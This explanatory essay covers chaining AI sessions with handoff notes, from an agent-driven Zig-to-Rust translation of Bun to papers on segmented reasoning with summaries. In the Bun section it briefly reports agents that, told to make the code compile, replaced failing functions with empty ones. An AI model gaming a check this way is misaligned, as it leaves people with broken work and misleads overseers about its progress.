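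Sumner began by talking to the model for three hours about how to express Zig code in Rust, and the model wrote the results into a guide. A group of sessions then went through the code and made a table of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. With the guide, the table and one Zig file, a new session could write the matching Rust file without knowing how the rest of Bun works. Two more sessions looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. When the new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the program sorted them by location and divided them among sessions in the same way.

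Sumner deliberately showed the reviewers only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, because he thinks a session that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted. As newcomers, the reviewers benefited from not knowing the reasoning, and they also had less to read.

| | C compiler | Bun in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 14 days | 11 days |
| Input tokens | 2 billion | 5.9 billion fresh, 72 billion cached |
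| Output tokens | 140 million | 690 million |
| Lines added | 100,000 | about 1 million |
| Output tokens per line | 1,400 | about 680 |
| Total cost | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |

The agents wrote about half as many tokens per line for Bun as for the compiler. This may be because translation requires less thought and less catching up than designing something new, but Sumner also used a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5, which may have contributed. He doesn't say how many sessions there were, so we can't work out the progress per session.

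His figures do show how misleading token counts can be. Output was less than 1% of all tokens, but it would account for 21% of the cost if fresh input cost $10 per million tokens and the other prices followed Anthropic's usual ratios. Cached reads would account for 44%. Those prices give a total of $165,500, which fits what he reports. Most of the cached-read cost is not catching up, since it includes resending the window to the model at every turn, long after the agent has understood its task.

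Some errors came from the handoffs. An agent put in a temporary value of 64, with a comment that a later phase of the work would supply the right one, but no later session did. As a result, Bun could handle only about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached that limit. This was one of 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. At another point, agents told to get the code to compile replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Sumner watched the process for most of the eleven days and changed the instructions when problems like these occurred, so the chain did have someone with a view of the whole project.

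He estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers about a year, or some 6,000 working hours. Running 64 sessions without a break would have used about 17,000 hours, but the true figure is lower because the record of changes has long gaps. This compares models with people, so it isn't an overhead factor, but it does suggest that a chain can translate a large program with far less than the 1,900-fold waste that some optimists were prepared to accept.

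The translation had advantages that a research project wouldn't have. Agents could settle any question about what the new program should do by checking the old one, and Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. Most agents were in a similar position to the clerks doing long multiplication, although each had a much bigger and more interesting piece of work. The job got harder when it required knowledge of the whole program. For example, splitting the code into about a hundred separately compiled parts created circular dependencies, and Sumner needed two more rounds of work to fix them.

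### What changes when a single run gets longer

Agents' step budgets have grown a great deal. Runs in Peng and colleagues' tests could last up to six hours, and those with Claude Opus 5 in one simple agent program averaged just over three. METR tracks a related quantity, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has risen from minutes to hours since 2023. But METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and a model may need much more or much less time. The rise is therefore a sign that models can use longer steps, but the time horizon does not measure b directly.

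Longer steps reduce the overhead factor, and they also raise the ceiling on progress when the amount to read grows with each step. In the earlier example of proportional reading time, lengthening steps from ten minutes to three hours would raise that ceiling from 70 minutes to 29.5 hours. Much of the pessimism about ten-minute turns therefore doesn't apply to today's agents.

However, a longer run doesn't necessarily come with a bigger context window. Opus 5's three-hour runs each produced about 750,000 tokens, enough to fill a 200,000-token window almost four times, not counting anything the model read. A model with a window that size would have to compact its context several times during such a run, so the run would itself be a chain, with a summary as each handoff.

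An agent may also gain nothing from the extra time. In those three-hour runs, Opus 5 solved 14 of the 100 tasks, as many as it solved with Claude Code in less than a third of the time.

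## Can language models keep progressing when each step sees only a short state?

When a coding agent summarises its context and continues, most of its state is still in the project's files. Competition mathematics is a better test of short notes, because the model has only its own text to work from. Several research teams have split a model's reasoning into segments, deleted most of the text after each one, and measured how often the model still found the right answer.

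### Keeping only the last ten pages

The simplest method needs no note-taking. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) had a model reason for about 8,000 tokens. A program then deleted everything except the question, the first 100 tokens (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000. The model continued for another 4,000 tokens before the program made the same cut again. Five segments gave 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers compare 8,000 tokens to twenty textbook pages, so each new segment started with about ten pages of earlier reasoning.

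They trained a small model, R1-Distill 1.5B, to work this way using reinforcement learning, which makes reasoning that succeeds on practice problems more likely. They trained a second copy on the same problems without cutting its reasoning into segments, and both copies could use up to 24,000 tokens. The segmented copy did better on three sets of competition problems, and as well or slightly better on graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. A third copy, limited to 8,000 tokens, scored 5.5 points lower than the segmented one, which suggests that the later segments did useful work.

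The segmented model also kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, with more segments than in training, while the unbroken one stopped improving at about its training length. After further training with up to 23 segments, the segmented model solved 49% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition.

Models may need to inherit much less than ten pages of text. Aghajohari and colleagues took R1-Distill models without the special training and cut the inherited text from 7,000 tokens to as few as 1,000, keeping the total amount of reasoning the same. This made almost no difference, so for these models a half-finished solution seems to fit on two or three pages. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model built for much longer contexts, did better when it could keep more. With a cut every 2,000 tokens, however, the same R1-Distill models almost never finished.

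### Writing a summary instead

A model can also write notes for its next segment. In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) cut 220,000 worked solutions into segments of up to 4,000 tokens and had another model summarise the progress after each one. They then trained models on the results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 44% of the AIME 2024 problems after this training and 33% after training on the uncut solutions. Its score with the new method rose over ten rounds. It also used more tokens on average, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Training seems to matter too. When the researchers stopped an R1-Distill model without this training, had it or another model summarise, and told it to continue, scores fell slightly on two of three tests.

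Their successor system used reinforcement learning, with segments of up to 6,000 tokens and summaries of up to 1,000. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1-Distill 1.5B scored 51% on AIME 2024 with this system, compared with 39% for unbroken reasoning with similar training. The segmented model again used more tokens, 23,400 on average instead of 18,300. But a version that was also rewarded for finishing in fewer rounds scored 44% with 13,100 tokens, 28% fewer than unbroken reasoning used. With a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, this version scored 49% with 13,500 tokens, and unbroken reasoning scored 50% with 17,200.

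The researchers also replaced the model's summaries with those of a different model. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 29% to 32% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 51% to 48% afterwards. The trained model had apparently learned to write notes that suited the way it would continue from them. This supports Rohin Shah's suggestion that chains of identical AI assistants could develop a way of cooperating that strangers in a relay don't have.

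### When every segment is a new attempt

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave each segment about 16,000 tokens, usually enough for the model to attempt the whole problem. The model then wrote a summary of its attempt in at most 2,048 tokens, and the next segment started from the problem and this summary.

On problems from HMMT, a harder mathematics competition, the trained four-billion-weight model went from 40% with one segment to 66% with 12 and nearly 70% with 32. The first 11 extra segments added about 26 points, and the next 20 added fewer than four. This doesn't prove that the later segments did less work, because the model had already solved the easier problems and the remaining ones may need much more work each. A model of the same size that specialises in long unbroken reasoning scored 62.5% on HMMT with up to 81,000 tokens, but it did better on AIME 2025, scoring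 81% against the segmented model's 75%.

Wu and colleagues had a language model label what each new segment did with the summary it received. Segments most often checked earlier results, and next most often tried a different approach. A segment that only confirms a correct result makes no net progress, but checking can be worthwhile if it catches enough wrong results.

They also tried shorter segments. Cutting them to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but at 4,000 nearly half the attempts stopped before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell substantially. At that length, the summaries contained only shallow progress, which encouraged the model to start over. This fits what skeptics expect of short turns, but the models in *InftyThink* worked well with 4,000 tokens and gained even with 2,000. The shortest useful turn therefore depends on the assistants' training as well as the problem.

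One test comes close to measuring whether a chain can solve problems its members can't. Wu and colleagues chose problems that an untrained model had failed in 256 separate attempts. They then ran 16 chains of 16 segments on each problem, again 256 segments in total, and counted the problem as solved if any chain succeeded. The untrained model solved 20% of the problems and the trained one nearly 35%. Some of these successes may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and might well succeed in another 256 attempts without any notes.

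### The methods on the same budget

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, compared several methods, each with a budget of 32,000 reasoning tokens. Their method cuts the text about every 4,000 tokens and has a separate model write a summary of at most 512 tokens. They trained the summary model with a reward that doesn't depend on the right answer. A summary scores well if a solver that reads it is about as likely to produce a given continuation as a solver that reads the full text.

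These are the percentages of correct answers with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the solver:

| Task | Unbroken | Last part kept | Reasoning Cache | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| Zebra (who lives in which house) | 48.1 | 52.2 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 37.5 | 35.7 | 39.9 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
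| Futoshiki (a number grid with inequalities) | 45.2 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 46.1 |

The budget doesn't count the tokens in the summaries, which could add up to an eighth more for the method with trained summaries. Giving unbroken reasoning that many extra tokens would hardly have helped on AIME, where it scored about 53% even with 128,000. Many of the long unbroken runs got stuck repeating the same text. On the puzzles, the model often wrote that it was giving up and then began repeating itself.

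With trained summaries, the AIME score at 128,000 tokens was 63%, about ten points higher than for unbroken reasoning. Over all the mathematics problems, Reasoning Cache did even better at that length and was still improving. So on mathematics, these small models reason better in a chain than in one long run, contrary to what the skeptics expected. But the unbroken solver is a weak baseline, because it deteriorates with length in a way that a person working alone wouldn't, and newer models may deteriorate less.

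### How much of each segment is inherited?

The next table shows what fraction of the combined inherited text and new reasoning is inherited, using the maximum lengths and excluding the question.

| Method | New reasoning per segment (tokens) | Inherited text (tokens) | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Markovian Thinker* | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| *InftyThink+* | 6,000 | 1,000 | 14% |
| *Reasoning Cache* | 16,000 | 2,000 | 11% |
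| Cao and Xie, second segment | 4,000 | 640 | 14% |
| Cao and Xie, later segments in mathematics | 4,000 | 4,200 | 52% |

In the first three methods, inherited text takes up the same share of what the model sees however long the chain gets. A model that makes some progress per segment despite this overhead can therefore go on indefinitely, as the clerks could. For mathematics, Cao and Xie kept the first summary and the seven latest ones, so the share levels off at about half. For Sokoban and Futoshiki they kept every summary, and by 128,000 tokens inherited text could make up about 80% of what the solver saw.

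That didn't leave the solver less room for new work, though it looks like the growing pile of notes that skeptics worry about. The researchers allowed about 4,000 new tokens per segment, however much the solver had to read. This allowance is reasonable until the summaries fill the context window.

### Erasing finished work

A model can sometimes delete its working without summarising everything else. In Yang, Srebro and colleagues' *PENCIL* (2025), a model learns to mark where a sub-task begins and where its answer begins and ends. A program then deletes the working and keeps the answer. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines the same rule with a store outside the context.

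Suppose the model must calculate 17 × 24 + 13 × 31. It opens a sub-task for the first product, writes 340 + 68, and answers 408. The program deletes the line with 340 and 68, leaving 408 next to the original question. The model does the same for the second product, gets 403, and adds the two to make 811. Sub-tasks can contain smaller sub-tasks, so this works like the tree of assistants in factored cognition, except that a single model goes through the branches one at a time.

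With this method, a model with only 25 million weights and a 2,048-token context solved 97% of a set of Einstein's puzzles, logic puzzles in which clues about neighbouring houses determine who owns what. The model had trained on such puzzles, so it didn't have to discover how to divide them up.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a model using this rule can simulate any Turing machine with optimal time and space. Up to constant factors, the model writes as many tokens as the machine takes steps, and needs only as much context as the machine uses tape.

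A rough argument shows how this is possible. Suppose the machine takes T steps and uses S squares of tape. The model repeatedly writes out S steps, copies the tape's current contents, and deletes everything before the copy. Each copy takes about as many tokens as the steps before it, so the handoffs only double the work, to about 2T tokens, however long the computation is. The context never holds much more than 3S tokens.

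This is far more practical than the method in Williams's theorem, though it can't save as much memory. It still requires a model whose weights carry out the right rules, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find them. It also doesn't make the state any smaller, so if a problem needs a million items available at once, the context has to hold all of them.

### A million moves without a mistake

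The most extreme division of work gives every model call a single move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

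Each call receives the overall strategy and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, and the next call starts from that position without seeing the history. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

To remove mistakes along the way, it had several calls vote on each move. To see how much voting can help, suppose a program keeps asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of the other. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the rest, and all wrong votes agree, the wrong answer wins with probability

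1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate per move is about one in a million, and the whole run has a one-in-three chance of success. With k = 4, the error rate is about one in 96 million, and the run succeeds 99% of the time. This takes about four calls per move, or 4.3 million calls for the run. The researchers similarly measured the error rate of single steps first, then used it to project what different setups would cost.

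Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes more often than not. If the model chose the right move only 40% of the time in some position, then with k = 4 the wrong move would win the vote about 84% of the time, and a larger k would make this worse. Even a few such positions would probably cause a million-move run to fail.

A call can also choose the right move and then write down the wrong position. *LEAD* (2026) tests one-move calls on the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, using a format that separates this error from choosing the wrong move. In the million-step experiment, having to report the new position gave each call more ways to fail, but the benefits of dividing the work so finely and correcting errors outweighed this.

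The result is strong evidence that language models can reliably follow a given procedure, but much weaker evidence that they can do research. Twenty disks on three pegs have 3²⁰ possible arrangements, so the state takes only about 32 bits and never grows. Every prompt included the strategy, and a short program that follows it can list all the moves in seconds.

### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

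Seeing only the current position may help a model as well as save space. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests what happens when a model can see its own earlier mistakes. The model gets a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, it looks up the words it is given and adds their numbers to a running total. It doesn't need to plan or know any facts, so the test isolates errors in carrying out instructions.

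The researchers varied the proportion of wrong answers in the earlier turns. A model made more mistakes when its own history contained more of them, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem, but newer models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

The researchers also read failed runs on more realistic tasks. Something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These estimates are uncertain because, as the researchers note, judging whether a step was correct is partly subjective.

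Cao and Xie found a steep decline in a similar test. They asked R1-Distill 1.5B to solve 64 unrelated multiplication problems in order, such as a three-digit number times a two-digit one. Without cuts, it got 47% right overall but fewer than 5% of the last few. When a program cut the text every 2,048 tokens and passed on only the final 256, the model got 74% right. It got 82% with trained summaries and 88% with a program that stated which problems were done and which came next. Cao and Xie attribute the decline to the length of the context, but longer contexts also contained more of the model's mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

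Deleting the history removes old mistakes only if the summary doesn't repeat them. In mathematics, about 30% of the items that Cao and Xie's checking program identified in summaries written before training were missing from the original reasoning or contradicted it. Training reduced this share to 7%. In later segments, a model given only the summary can't check it against the original reasoning.

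In Futoshiki puzzles, one segment of Reasoning Cache sometimes wrongly concluded that no solution existed, and later segments repeated the error. In other cases, a later wrong answer replaced a correct one. With 128,000 tokens, the method would have scored 50% if it had stopped at the first complete answer, but it scored about 41% after all eight segments. In the same comparison on mathematics, with the same model and method, continuing raised the score from 43% to 52%.

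Aghajohari and colleagues saw similar damage without any handoffs. When a model tried to finish, they removed its ending, added the word "Wait" and made it continue. Repeating this up to 20 times increased the average reasoning length of R1-Distill 1.5B from 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, but accuracy fell steadily. In one example, the model reached the correct answer three times, then reopened questions it had already settled and ended with a wrong answer.

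### Tasks with more to remember

Most of these experiments use problems that a strong student can solve in an hour or two and write up on a page or two. The setters know that a short solution exists, and even a model that forgets most of its working may find it again. Cao and Xie's trained summaries kept only 27% of the items that their program identified in the mathematical reasoning. The summaries still led to more correct answers than the full text, so most of that text wasn't needed for the next segment.

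Crosswords are harder to continue from a short text because every word a solver finds limits the words that cross it. Aghajohari and colleagues chose them for this reason. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B did about as well with segments as without on 7-by-7 grids, but did worse with segments on 14-by-14 grids. Neither model had been trained to work in segments.

The larger grid has only 196 squares, so its letters would easily fit into the thousands of tokens that a segment inherits. But the program kept only the latest text, which might not include a word the model had found much earlier. A solver may also want to remember which words are doubtful and what the alternatives were. In Cao and Xie's Sokoban test, models that inherited only the latest text often lost track of where the targets were and how they had numbered the squares.

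Proofs resemble research more than problems with a numerical answer do, because each step has to be right. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model to write proofs using Reasoning Cache, with a reward based on marking criteria instead of a final number. Training with the summaries was more stable and gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning, although the two trained models did about equally well when they had only one segment. This suggests that summaries can help with arguments as well as calculations, but a competition proof doesn't require building a new theory over many turns.

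*MemGym* (2026) replaced part of an agent's history with summaries while the agent worked on programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved as many tasks as before, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved slightly fewer, and GPT-OSS-120B's results dropped the most. The agents could reread the code, so the summaries didn't have to contain it. Summaries helped more in long conversations and web tasks, where an agent has to remember what a customer asked for or which items it has already dealt with. On the programming tasks, the summaries made the context only about 1.3 to 1.5 times shorter, which left it much longer than the short notes that a long chain might have to rely on.
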